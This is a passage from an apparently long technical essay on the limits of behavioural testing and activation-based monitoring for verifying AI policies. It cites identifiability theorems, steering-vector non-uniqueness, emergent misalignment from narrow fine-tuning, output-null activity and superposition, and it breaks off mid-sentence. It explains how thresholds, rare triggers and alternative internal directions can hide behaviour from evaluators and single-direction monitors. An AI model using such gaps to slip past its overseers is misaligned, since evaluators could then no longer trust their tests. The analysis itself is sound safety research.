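A small parameter dimension therefore measures the distance from a known starting point. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret their numbers this way, as the length of a task's description for someone who already has the pretrained model. For someone without that model, a description of the 13-parameter policy would also have to include the base model's 7.6 billion weights.

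In an extreme case, a system could contain two unrelated networks, each with a billion weights, and a single number that decides which one handles the inputs. One parameter is enough to index this family of policies. An evaluator who works out the number learns which network is running but nothing about what it will do in an untested situation.

Few parameters can still help an evaluator who knows the base model well. For some smooth families with $r$ parameters, $2r + 1$ experiments are enough to tell the members apart, which would be 27 for $r = 13$. But it would be a mistake to expect a small update to have small effects. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, the most restricted updates caused the broadest misbehaviour:

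| Update | Misaligned responses to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% |
| All weights | 0.3% |

The proposed explanation is that when training can change only a little in a model, the easiest change is to strengthen a harmful character the model can already play, whereas a model with more freedom to change learns the narrow coding habit. The pattern isn't a general rule, because it did not appear in the 7B and 14B models, and training all the weights on bad medical advice did cause broad misbehaviour. Still, it is enough to show that the size of an update can't be used to measure how much testing a model needs.

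### Other routes to the same behaviour

Suppose that adding a direction $v$ reliably makes a model sycophantic. It doesn't follow that the model is sycophantic only when its activity lies along $v$. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short argument. For weak steering of strength $\alpha$, the model's output scores are approximately

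$o \approx o_0 + \alpha J v$,

where $o_0$ is the output without steering and the matrix $J$ describes how the scores respond to small changes in activity. If some direction $v_0$ has no effect, so that $J v_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ produce the same output, and no behavioural test can distinguish them. One weakness is that $J$ changes from prompt to prompt. A direction that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another, and the argument doesn't establish that any direction is ineffective on all of them.

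Their experiments on two small models are suggestive but not conclusive. Adding random perpendicular directions to $v$ hardly changed its effect, but the altered vector still contained all of $v$, so this mainly shows that random directions do little. In a better test, they extracted a vector for each of five traits in two ways. The cosine between the two vectors for a trait ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet both vectors produced text with similar trait scores. Similar scores could also mean that neither vector had much effect.

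The early persona vectors in OLMo-3 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final vectors but still steered the finished model. They may have steered it through the component they share with the final vectors, so this doesn't prove there is a separate route either.

The fine-tuning experiments are stronger evidence. Removing the insecure-code direction did not stop the model trained on medical advice from misbehaving, and removing that model's own direction stopped only about half of the misbehaviour. Different directions therefore seem to be able to produce the same kind of behaviour, and there could be very many of them if networks represent more features than they have units (superposition). A monitor that watches one known direction can detect some misbehaviour, but a normal reading doesn't mean the model is behaving well.

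## When a few measurements identify a policy

An evaluator who knows in advance which policies are possible can identify the right one from as little as a handful of actions, without knowing which internal direction produced them. This is the best case for behavioural summaries, and theorems support it.

### One measurement per weight

Suppose a drone holds its height by adjusting its thrust according to

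$a = w_1 e + w_2 v + w_3 c$,

where $e$ is its distance below the target height, $v$ is its upward speed and $c$ is the error it has accumulated so far. An evaluator knows this formula but not the three weights, and records the drone's action in three situations:

| $e$ | $v$ | $c$ | Action $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

The first row gives $w_1 = 2$. The second gives $2 + w_2 = -1$, so $w_2 = -3$, and the third then gives $w_3 = 0.5$. The evaluator can now predict the action in every situation without further tests. For example, when $e = 4$, $v = 2$ and $c = -2$, the action will be $8 - 6 - 1 = 1$.

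Identifying a linear policy with $r$ unknown weights takes $r$ measurements, as long as the measured situations are linearly independent. If the third situation had been $(2, 1, 0)$, the sum of the first two, the action would have been 1 whatever the value of $w_3$. An evaluator who picks situations at random from a continuous range will almost never get an exact linear dependence like this.

### Why nonlinear families can need 2r + 1

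When the action depends nonlinearly on the parameters, $r$ measurements may leave several candidate policies. If a measurement gives $\cos\theta$, for instance, the parameter could be $\theta$ or $-\theta$. A second measurement often identifies the policy, but not always. Two measurements map a one-parameter family of policies to a curve in the plane, and that curve can cross itself. At a crossing, two different policies give the same two results. Changing the measurements slightly moves the crossing but does not remove it. With a third measurement, the curve lies in three-dimensional space, where it almost never crosses itself.

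Sontag (2003) proves the general version in *For Differential Equations with r Parameters, 2r+1 Experiments Are Enough for Identification*. For a family with $r$ parameters, a single set of $2r + 1$ randomly chosen experiments can distinguish every pair of members that any experiment can distinguish.

The number comes from counting dimensions. Let $\beta(\theta, u)$ be the result of experiment $u$ on the policy with parameters $\theta$, and suppose it takes $m$ numbers to specify an experiment. An unlucky case consists of two different policies, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and $q$ experiments that all fail to tell them apart. It takes $2r$ numbers to specify the policies and $qm$ to specify the experiments. But every experiment has to satisfy the equation $\beta(\theta_1, u) = \beta(\theta_2, u)$, which removes one degree of freedom, so the unlucky cases have dimension at most

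$2r + qm - q$.

With $q = 2r + 1$ this is $qm - 1$, one less than the dimension of all choices of $q$ experiments. Unlucky choices exist, but a random choice has zero probability of being one, just as a random point in a square has zero probability of landing on a given line.

With only $2r$ experiments the argument fails, and for some families the conclusion fails too. One of Sontag's examples has a single parameter $\theta > 0$ and the response

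$\beta(\theta, u) = \cos\theta + u\sin\theta + u^2 e^{\theta}\sin 2\theta$.

For any two values of $u$ that an evaluator tests, some pair of $\theta$ values gives policies that agree on both but differ elsewhere. Three random values of $u$ are enough to identify the policy. An evaluator who already knows the approximate parameters may need fewer experiments, since near most parameter values some set of $r$ experiments is enough.

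The theorem guarantees that the measurements will find any difference the available experiments could reveal, which may not be enough to identify every parameter. Sontag illustrates this with a model of a cell that produces an enzyme. The model has five parameters, and the experimenter measures only the messenger RNA from which the cell makes the enzyme. Eleven measurements at random times are enough to distinguish any settings that the RNA level can distinguish. But infinitely many settings keep that level constant at 1, so no number of measurements can tell them apart. If the experimenter can also add a substance that neutralises the enzyme, any two settings can be distinguished, and measurements at 11 random combinations of concentration and time identify all five parameters. Similarly, an evaluator with a restricted range of tests could find no difference between two policies that would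 differ under other conditions.

### Policies with a threshold

The proof also requires the response to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Polynomials, exponentials and sines are analytic. Two analytic functions that agree throughout a region of a connected space agree everywhere, so two distinguishable policies can agree only on a thin set of experiments. Without analyticity, the equation $\beta(\theta_1, u) = \beta(\theta_2, u)$ might hold across a whole region and remove no degrees of freedom.

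Sontag's counterexample is a one-parameter family of policies that no finite set of tests can fully tell apart. Each policy does nothing while its input $u$ is below a threshold $\theta$ and responds above it. Any two policies with thresholds above the largest tested input give identical results on every test, even if the response is smooth. A single ReLU unit with output $\max(0, u - \theta)$ behaves this way.

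One can make the threshold analytic by rounding it off:

$a(u) = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-10(u - \theta)}}$.

The theorem now applies, and one exact measurement identifies $\theta$. With noisy measurements, though, identifying $\theta$ can be impossible in practice. Suppose the evaluator tests only inputs in the safe range, between 0 and 1, and $\theta$ is either 5 or 6. At $u = 1$ the two policies' actions differ by about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. If each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, the evaluator would need more than $10^{28}$ repeats to reduce the noise to the size of that difference. Outside the safe range, at $u = 5.5$, one policy's action is 0.993 and the other's is 0.007.

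Even for the drone, noise can make a weight hard to estimate when the situations are independent but nearly dependent. Suppose each recorded action has noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the evaluator uses $(1, 1, 0.01)$ as the third situation instead of $(1, 1, 1)$. To find $w_3$, the evaluator subtracts the second action from the third and divides by 0.01, which multiplies the noise by 100. The estimate then has a standard deviation of about 7, while the true weight is 0.5. The original situation gave a standard deviation of 0.07, and matching that would require averaging 10,000 repeats of each of the two measurements. Randomly chosen situations are unlikely to be exactly dependent, but they are often nearly so.

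### Reconstructing a state from successive observations

Sontag assumes that the experimenter can restart the system from the same initial state for each experiment. Someone watching a robot operate usually can't restart it this way and sees only a sequence of actions. Delay-embedding theorems apply here. They concern the state of a running system, whose parameters can remain unknown.

Let $x$ be the combined state of the policy and its environment, and let $T$ be the rule that carries it one step forward. The observer has access to one number per step, $h(x)$. The states that the system keeps returning to form its attractor, which has dimension $d$. Takens proved in 1981 that for smooth attractors, more than $2d$ successive observations

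$h(x),\ h(Tx),\ \ldots,\ h(T^{k-1}x)$

generically determine the state. Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli extended this in 1991 to attractors of any shape, including fractals. In the form that Barański, Gutman and Śpiewak (2018) give in *A probabilistic Takens theorem*, $d$ is the box-counting dimension, which measures how quickly the number of small balls needed to cover the attractor grows as the balls shrink. The rule $T$ must never send two states to the same place or stretch distances without limit. "Generically" means that the result holds after one adds almost any polynomial to $h$, which excludes useless observations such as a constant.

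As before, the $2d$ arises because it takes $2d$ numbers to specify two states, and each observation on which they agree leaves one fewer of those numbers free to vary.

For example, suppose a walking robot's state is a phase $\varphi$ on a closed loop, so $d = 1$, and the observer sees a joint angle proportional to $\cos\varphi$. One reading leaves two possible phases, one with the joint swinging forward and one with it swinging back. A second reading shows which way the joint is moving, so two readings are enough in this case. Three are enough for nearly any observation of a loop.

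The theorem also limits how many states can repeat after a few steps. If every state repeated after two steps, the third reading would match the first, and further readings would add no information.

An evaluator who only requires the result to hold with probability one needs about half as many observations. Barański and colleagues prove that more than $d$ observations are enough to identify the state, except for a set of states with zero probability. This guarantee is more useful for bounding a failure rate than for ruling out all failures.

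However, an evaluator usually has to use the policy's actions as given and can't adjust $h$. *Prevalence of Delay Embeddings with a Fixed Observation Function* (2018) keeps the observation fixed and varies the system instead. Its proof requires $4d + 2$ readings, although earlier work suggested that $2d + 1$ would be enough. For a two-dimensional attractor, that means ten readings instead of five.

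The readings must also be far enough apart in time. If the robot's phase advances by 0.01 radians between readings, the phases $\pi/2$ and $-\pi/2$ produce the pairs $(0, -0.01)$ and $(0, 0.01)$, and sensor noise of 0.05 would hide the difference. If the phase advances by a quarter of a cycle, the pairs are $(0, -1)$ and $(0, 1)$.

*A Note on Simulation-Based Inference by Matching Random Features* (2021) extends the embedding result to statistical models. Matching $2d + 1$ randomly chosen features of the output, used as summary statistics, can identify a model from a family with $d$ parameters.

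### What an evaluator has to assume

To use these results on a policy, an evaluator needs several conditions to hold at once:

- The evaluator knows the family. The drone's three actions determine the weights only if the formula is right. A fourth measurement that disagrees with the prediction would refute the formula, but one that agrees wouldn't prove it.
- The measurements are generic. Sontag's experiments come from a continuous space, whereas the prompts for a language model are discrete. The delay theorem likewise needs observations on a continuous scale. If a maze agent has four possible moves, three moves in a row can take only 64 different values, which can't locate a point on a loop.
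- There is no noise, or so little that the differences between candidates remain visible.
- The policy and its environment don't change between measurements. A policy that goes on learning during the tests, or carries memories from one test to the next, breaks this condition unless the description of its state includes the changes.
- The behaviour depends on the whole state. Some internal states may never reach the output, and observations of the output can't recover them.

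*On Identifiability of Nonlinear ODE Models and Applications in Viral Dynamics* (Miao, Xia and colleagues, 2011) describes checking identifiability as the first step in determining the unknown parameters of differential equations fitted to infection data. People who evaluate trained neural networks rarely have a family of equations to check, but they can instead collect many policies and learn from them which measurements are informative.

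### Predicting reward from a few probing states

*Policy Evaluation Networks* and *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* both train a model to predict a policy's reward from its fingerprint, the actions the policy takes in a few learned probing states.

*Policy Evaluation Networks* reports a main test on CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. The experimenters generated 1,000 random policies and ran each one 100 times to measure its average reward. They discarded every policy that scored above 30 out of a possible 100 and used the rest to train a predictor of average reward. The predictor's input was a fingerprint of 40 numbers, made up of the policy's probabilities for two actions in each of twenty probing states. To test the predictor, they took five new random policies and repeatedly changed their weights in the direction that raised the predicted reward. All five improved to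 near the maximum, well beyond anything in the training set.

The method failed for networks with a hidden layer when its input was the raw weights instead of the fingerprint. *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (2022) attributes this to the many settings of the weights that produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, reordering the 30 hidden units in one of the CartPole networks changes the list of weights but not the policy, and there are about $10^{32}$ such orderings. They all have the same fingerprint. For linear policies, which have no hidden units to reorder, weights and fingerprints worked about equally well.

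*General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* reduced the number of states the most. The experimenters recorded the actions that a near-optimal policy for Swimmer, a simulated worm, took in three learned probing states. Each action has two components, so the record contained six numbers. They then trained a new, randomly initialised network to reproduce only those three actions. The new network earned a reward of 355, against 364 for the original, although networks of this kind have about 70,000 weights. Five states were enough for a reward of 2,200 in the one-legged Hopper. In the two-legged Walker, the method needed at least 50 to learn a policy with a reward above 2,000.

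The experiment shows only that an ordinary network fitted to three of a swimmer's actions produces sensible actions elsewhere. Training from random weights tends to produce a smooth function between the fitted points. The three actions don't determine how a swimmer behaves, because someone could deliberately train a policy that behaves terribly everywhere else and still has a perfectly matching fingerprint.

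The predictor did work on a kind of policy it had not been trained on. The experimenters trained it on networks with two hidden layers, then used it to improve a linear policy, which reached a reward of 345, compared with 360 for the best network in training. This was possible because the fingerprint depends on a policy's actions, not its architecture. The experimenters also trained a predictor on image classifiers that were at most 12% accurate on handwritten digits, and used it to produce a classifier that was about 65% accurate.

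These are good results for predicting average performance. The predictors estimated total reward (or classification loss), and the tests checked whether they could guide improvement. But neither paper tested whether a fingerprint could reveal a rare failure in a policy that scores well on average, and training a predictor to minimise error in reward is unlikely to teach it to detect such failures.

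### Compressing a family of policies

A fingerprint that predicts reward can ignore everything else about the policy. Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *From Parameters to Behaviors*, instead tried to preserve behaviour without reference to any task. They generated between 10,000 and 100,000 random policies per experiment and kept the tenth whose actions differed most from those of similar policies. They then trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder squeezes each policy's weights into a few numbers and a decoder turns these back into weights. The training compared the actions of the original and decoded policies in a sample of states:

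$\mathcal{L} = \text{average of } \left\lVert \pi_{\text{original}}(s) - \pi_{\text{decoded}}(s) \right\rVert^2$.

The decoded weights could therefore be completely different as long as the actions matched.

At the extreme, a single number replaced 121,801 weights, a compression of five orders of magnitude. To assess what survived, Tenedini and colleagues decoded policies from across the compressed space and divided their performance by that of the policies in the training set. These are the results for their largest networks in Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, with 50,000 generated policies:

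| Task | One number | Two numbers | Three numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Keep a high speed | 0.68 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Stay high up | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

One number was enough for reaching the goal, but compressing policies that far lost about a third of the performance on speed and half on height. Few policies in the training set were good at staying high, and the autoencoder used little or none of its latent space to represent that behaviour. Using more numbers barely helped. For HalfCheetah, a more complicated two-legged runner, five numbers recovered about 55% of the performance on front and back flips, while 16 recovered all of it.

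Tenedini and colleagues conjecture that the dimension of the space of behaviours depends on the environment, not on the size of the network. The results are compatible with this, since a few numbers were often enough for networks of very different sizes, but they are not a direct measurement of the dimension. The policies were also random networks, so the autoencoder would have had no examples of behaviour that training can produce but random weights almost never do.

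The autoencoder's training did not use these tasks, so the experiment tested generalisation to new tasks but not to new kinds of policy. Performance recovery also shows only that the compressed space contains some good policies for each task. If someone encoded a policy with a dangerous quirk, the decoded version could lose the quirk and still score well.

Fraschini, Tenedini and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression*, point out the further weakness that small differences in action can build up. If two steering policies differ by 0.001 radians at every step, their headings differ by one radian, or 57 degrees, after 1,000 steps. Under a known bound, the difference in the states two policies visit is at most the number of steps times the largest difference in their actions, so a close match in actions guarantees less over a longer run. The bound also needs the largest difference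 over all states, while the training loss is an average over sampled states.

They therefore compared policies by the states each one visits. From 50,000 random policies, they kept the 5% that added most to the variety of states visited and trained the autoencoder to reproduce the overall distribution of states. In Hopper, searching the new compressed space found good policies, while searching the action-based one failed. For hopping backwards, the new version found a policy that outperformed every policy in the training set. On the simpler tasks, the two versions performed about equally well.

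This result extends beyond the best training example, but the candidates still came from an autoencoder trained on random policies, and Fraschini and colleagues acknowledge that the variety of that set limits what the method can achieve. Their objective is also less useful for verification because it matches the states visited by the whole population and, by design, doesn't require each decoded policy to resemble its original. Two policies could exchange behaviours without changing the states the population visits overall. That is fine when searching for a good policy, but an evaluator has to verify a particular one.

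### The dimension of a family and of one policy's activity

In Sontag's theorem, $r$ is the dimension of the parameter space for the whole family of candidate policies. The participation ratio measures the effective dimension of a single policy's activity, and either number can be much larger than the other.

A policy can have thousands of hidden units that all rise and fall together. Its activity then lies on a line, so its participation ratio is exactly 1. If its action equals its position along that line, and that position is a degree-20 polynomial in a sensor reading, an evaluator who knows all this still has 21 unknown coefficients and needs 21 measurements. An evaluator who knows nothing about the function's form can't identify it with any finite number of measurements. But if a network's weights are all public except for one number that multiplies its output, a single measurement identifies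 the network even when its participation ratio is 500, provided the output it multiplies isn't zero.

An evaluator can learn $r$ from how the policy was made, for example by fine-tuning 13 numbers in a known model, but not from a recording of activity. So putting the participation ratio of 7 from a monkey's motor cortex into $2r + 1$ doesn't show that 15 tests are enough.

The participation ratio is a poor substitute for the $d$ in the delay theorem, even though that $d$ does describe a single running system. The earlier example of a cloud with one large eigenvalue and 999 small ones had a participation ratio of about 4, which would suggest that nine successive observations are enough. If the cloud fills all its directions, its dimension is 1,000 and the theorem requires 2,001. Even 2,001 observations would locate the system only among the states on its attractor, so they wouldn't determine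 what the policy does in a situation that takes it off the attractor.

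## Variance and influence on behaviour

How much activity varies along a direction and how much that direction affects the action are separate quantities. Suppose an action $a$ is a weighted sum of the positions $z_i$ along several uncorrelated directions:

$a = g_1 z_1 + g_2 z_2 + \dots + g_N z_N$.

The weight $g_i$ is the change in the action when $z_i$ increases by one. If the variance along direction $i$ is $\lambda_i$, the variance of the action is

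$\text{Var}(a) = \sum_i g_i^2 \lambda_i$.

PCA and the participation ratio use the variances $\lambda_i$ and ignore the weights $g_i$. A direction with a variance of 100 and a weight of 0.01 contributes 0.01 to the action's variance, while one with a variance of 0.01 and a weight of 10 contributes 1. In a policy with just these two directions, the first accounts for 99.99% of the variance in the activity, but the second causes 99% of the variance in the action.

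This is a problem for the second claim of the inference, that the directions with the most variance control the action. Large activity that doesn't affect the action is also a problem for the third claim, that behaviour reveals the internal state.

### Output-null activity and observability

If a policy's action is the sum of its two units' activity, $a = r_1 + r_2$, then raising $r_1$ by 5 and lowering $r_2$ by 5 leaves the action unchanged. Activity along this direction is output-null, meaning it doesn't change the current action, and its variance can be arbitrarily large.

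The motor cortex seems to use such directions to prepare movements. It becomes active well before an arm moves, yet the muscles hardly respond. Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, found that while a monkey held still and prepared to move, the changes in its motor cortex activity cancelled out in the weighted sums that drive the muscles.

Whether an observer can ever detect output-null activity depends on what happens to it next. A system is observable if its outputs over time are enough to work out its internal state. Let $p$ be the position along the direction that sets the action, so $a = p$, and let $q$ be the position along an output-null direction. Suppose they change at each step according to

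$p_{t+1} = 0.5\,p_t + b\,q_t$ and $q_{t+1} = 0.9\,q_t$.

If $b = 0$, $q$ never affects any action, so observing the actions cannot reveal it. If $b = 0.1$, $q$ affects the next action. Starting from $p = 2$ and $q = 30$, the first action is 2 and the second is $1 + 3 = 4$. An observer who knows the equations can then calculate $q = (4 - 1)/0.1 = 30$.

A linear system with $N$ units, $h_{t+1} = A h_t$ and $a_t = c^\top h_t$, is observable exactly when the matrix with rows $c^\top, c^\top A, \ldots, c^\top A^{N-1}$ has rank $N$. In the example, the rows are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, b)$, so the rank is 1 if $b = 0$ and 2 otherwise. Even when the rank is 2, noise can make the estimate of $q$ inaccurate, as it did for the drone's nearly dependent situations. If $b = 0.001$ and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 56, nearly twice the true value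 of $q$.

The coupling $b$ may also depend on the situation. If it is 0 until a cue arrives and 1 afterwards, tests without the cue will never reveal $q$, although $q$ determines what happens once the cue arrives. Motor preparation appears to be similar. Churchland, in *Motor Networks*, compares preparatory activity to the initial position and velocity of an object, which determine its later path. A trigger then changes the network's dynamics and the movement begins. Movements can also be held back without cancellation. *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement* describes a brainstem circuit that works as a switch, blocking rapid eye movements until it is time for them.

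Output-null activity can therefore strongly affect later behaviour, but not all of it necessarily does. In the model from *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, preparation has to be accurate only along directions that affect the coming movement, and activity can fluctuate freely along the rest. A recording made during preparation doesn't show which activity will affect the movement and which won't.

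Observability also applies to language models. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's state as the tokens in its context window. An observer who can see all of them knows the state and, given the weights, could recompute every activation. But if the provider adds a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that the user can't see, different internal trajectories can produce the same visible text. Knowing a model's current state also doesn't tell an observer how it would respond to a different prompt.

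### Pressing a handle in one direction

*Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* (Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence of large activity that doesn't show in behaviour. Two macaques performed a task with an output dimension of one, pushing forward on a fixed handle. The force set the height of a Pac-Man icon on a screen, and the monkeys had to keep the icon on a scrolling path of dots. The paths required constant forces, ramps and waves of up to 3 Hz, with 12 force profiles for one monkey and 11 for the other.

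Amematsro and colleagues recorded 1,257 neurons from the first monkey and 864 from the second, pooled over many sessions. They also recorded 134 motor units. Each motor unit mirrors the activity of one neuron in the spinal cord, so these recordings show the commands that reach the muscles. Four principal components explained 90% of the variance in the motor units, but explaining the same share in the motor cortex took more than 75 in both monkeys.

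Trials lasted 2.25 to 6 seconds, much longer than a reach, which raises the limit on dimensionality that Gao and colleagues derived for motor cortex. But the motor units were active in the same task and could be described with only four components, so trial length alone doesn't produce high dimensionality.

A single weighted sum of the cortical neurons' activity still predicted the force with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.99 in one monkey and 0.96 in the other. The direction of this sum accounted for at most 13% and 7% of the variance in cortical activity, respectively, compared with up to 73% in the motor units. Most of the cortical activity was therefore output-null with respect to force.

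Much of the remaining activity seems to reflect how the monkey was producing the force. When the target changed slowly, the monkeys could keep correcting the gap between the icon and the dots. Fast waves left too little time for this, and the monkeys' errors suggest that they used a learned template instead. The cortex used partly different directions for different kinds of profile. Overlap between groups of profiles was measured on an index from 0 (no shared directions) to 1 (all shared). It averaged 0.41 and 0.51 in the cortex of the two monkeys and 0.85 in the motor units. For constant forces compared with fast waves, the cortical values were 0.14 and 0.35.

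A search for activity patterns that switch on and off found about 26 in one monkey and 24 in the other. An average profile used only six or seven of them, and no pattern accounted for more than a few per cent of the variance. When Amematsro and colleagues left out the group of patterns active during slow increases in force, they could no longer decode those increases properly. Because they changed only the analysis and not the brain, this doesn't prove that the monkey needed those patterns to push.

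The strongest test compared two versions of the game that required the same force. In the inverted version, pushing harder moved the icon down, and the dot paths were upside down. After long practice, the monkeys produced closely matched forces in both versions. Their neural activity traced paths of nearly the same shape, but in a different location and along partly different directions. One fixed weighted sum of that activity still predicted the force in both versions.

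The forces weren't perfectly matched, so Amematsro and colleagues checked whether the small differences could explain the result. They changed the game's sensitivity until one monkey had to push 67% harder for the same height. Its cortical activity changed much less than it did between the normal and inverted versions, so the force differences are an unlikely explanation. They couldn't rule out a direct effect of what the monkeys saw, such as the colour of the dots, but earlier work makes that unlikely too.

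Someone who saw only the force could not tell which version a monkey was playing until it made a small error. The monkeys' rapid corrections had opposite signs in the two versions, so the internal difference affected behaviour only when there was an error to correct.

### Same output, different internals

In artificial networks, one can produce this separation between variance and output deliberately. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks to produce either a clockwise or an anticlockwise rotation. Some networks started with small output weights and others with large ones. The output is

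$z = \rho\,\lVert w \rVert\,\lVert x \rVert$,

where $\lVert w \rVert$ is the length of the output weights, $\lVert x \rVert$ is the length of the activity vector, and $\rho$ is how well the two line up. If the activity has a length of 10 and the output has to be 1, weights of length 0.1 require perfect alignment ($\rho = 1$), while weights of length 10 require almost none ($\rho = 0.01$).

The two kinds of network needed four and five components to explain 90% of the variance, so they look nearly the same by this measure. But the top two components reproduced the output with an $R^2$ of 0.99 in the network with small weights and only 0.005 in the one with large weights, which needed eight for a good fit. In the large-weight network, the activity along the top two components rotated the same way for both tasks, even though the outputs rotated in opposite directions. Schuessler and colleagues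 found a similar pattern across five neuroscience tasks.

How different can the internals of two networks be if their outputs are identical? For linear networks, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, give an exact answer. A two-layer linear network computes $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$. If you multiply $W_1$ by any invertible matrix $Q$ and compensate in the next layer,

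$W_1 \to Q W_1$ and $W_2 \to W_2 Q^{-1}$,

the output doesn't change for any input. Suppose the hidden activity has ten directions, each with a variance of 1, and $Q$ stretches one of them by a factor of 100. That direction's variance becomes 10,000, and the participation ratio drops from 10 to about 1.002. The network still behaves in exactly the same way. Braun and colleagues even chose weights that arranged the hidden activity in the shape of an elephant.

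Training doesn't produce a random $Q$. Braun and colleagues prove that robustness to noise in the weights forces the hidden activity to match the structure of the task, but neither robustness to noisy inputs nor good generalisation does. Disturbing the weights is therefore a sensible way to distinguish two networks with the same behaviour.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so one picture shows its behaviour on every possible input. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. For the second network, Kumar and colleagues gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to copy the skull, which produced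 a picture that looks identical.

In the bred network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units handle features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, symmetry appears only in the final layer, and the two halves of the skull come from unrelated patterns. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation, in which the network computes one regularity in several disconnected pieces that interfere with things that should be independent.

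They then varied single weights. In the bred network, this opened the mouth or made one eye wink, and the picture remained a skull. In the copy, it produced meaningless distortions. They chose which examples to print, but they also released the complete set. Changing the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes, also distorted the copy more than the bred network. This is evidence against the objection that the copy's units look disorganised only because they are the wrong axes, and that a rotation would reveal tidy features.

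It is less clear how much this matters for verification. Both networks give the right colour for every pixel, so an evaluator who checked all the pixels would be right to approve either of them. The difference matters if somebody later changes the weights, for example by fine-tuning or compressing the network. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) extends the idea to networks that keep learning. The evidence for fractured representations in language models is much weaker. In Kumar and colleagues' first example, GPT-3, a 2020 model, correctly added pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. The example rests on three trials of each version.

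### Small activity with large effects

In the opposite case, the policy relies on a direction with little variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, created this case by training a four-layer network to report two features of lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one particular input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Each feature had its own output, so both were equally important to the task. The network learned to report both perfectly on new lists.

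*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature accounted for over half of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard one for only about 5%. A plot of the top two principal components shows two distinct clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and hardly any trace of the hard one. Anyone who looked only at this plot would conclude that the network computes just the easy feature, when it computes both.

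The weak direction does control the output. Lampinen and colleagues computed a difference vector for each feature, as in the persona experiments, and added or subtracted multiples of it. This flipped the network's answer about that feature for every input and left the other answer unchanged unless the push was very large. The hard feature needed a smaller push than the easy one. In terms of the earlier formula, the hard feature had a low $\lambda$ and a high $g$.

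Several things affected how much variance a feature received:

- **Learning order.** Networks usually learn easy features first, and features learned earlier get more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it.
- **Frequency.** Features present in 10% of the training examples got less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the network reported both perfectly.
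- **Position in the output.** In transformers, features that the model had to report earlier in a sequence generally got more variance near the output.

The bias towards easy features isn't universal. In one type of image network, shape accounted for more variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn, and one combination of training settings slightly favoured the hard feature. These exceptions make variance less useful as a guide to importance, because its relation to difficulty depends on the architecture and the training settings.

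The frequency result is the most worrying for verification because evaluators are most likely to miss a policy's responses to rare situations, and those responses are also likely to account for little of the variance in the policy's internals.

Homomorphic encryption, an extreme example used by Lampinen and colleagues, shows that a system can work correctly without its main activity patterns reflecting what it computes. This technique lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The results are correct, but the patterns in the computer's memory look unrelated to the quantities it is computing. Nobody has suggested that ordinary training produces anything like this.

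### More features than dimensions

A layer can also linearly represent many more features than it has dimensions, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of a large language model, calls superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains that a purely linear network can't do this well. The best it can do is store the principal components, but a slight nonlinearity removes this limit.

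To see how, take three features and only two units, much like the example of three colours in two dimensions in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026). Give the features directions 120° apart:

$(1,\ 0)$, $\left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$ and $\left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$.

To read a feature, the next layer projects the activity onto that feature's direction and applies ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. Suppose each active feature has size 1. If only the first is active, the projections are 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which is exactly correct. If the first two are active, the readings are ½, ½ and 0, which are weaker but still identify the right pair. If all three are active, their directions add up to zero, so the activity is the same as if none were.

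Superposition therefore works when few features are active at once. Even then, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a width that grows nearly with the square of the number of active features.

The two-unit layer has a linear dimension of two, yet it can represent three separate conditions, each of which could trigger a different action. A behavioural summary with one measurement per dimension would miss at least one of these conditions. In a language model with thousands of units per layer and many rarely active features, such a summary could miss far more. The participation ratio can't reveal the extra conditions because it can't exceed the number of units.

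### One input in a million

Even a feature with a direction of its own can be almost invisible to measures of dimension if it is rarely active. Suppose a policy's activity has ten directions, each with a variance of 1. An eleventh direction is silent except on one input in a million, when its activity jumps to 100. Its variance is

$\dfrac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 100^2 = 0.01$

(subtracting the squared mean changes this by only $10^{-8}$). The participation ratio becomes

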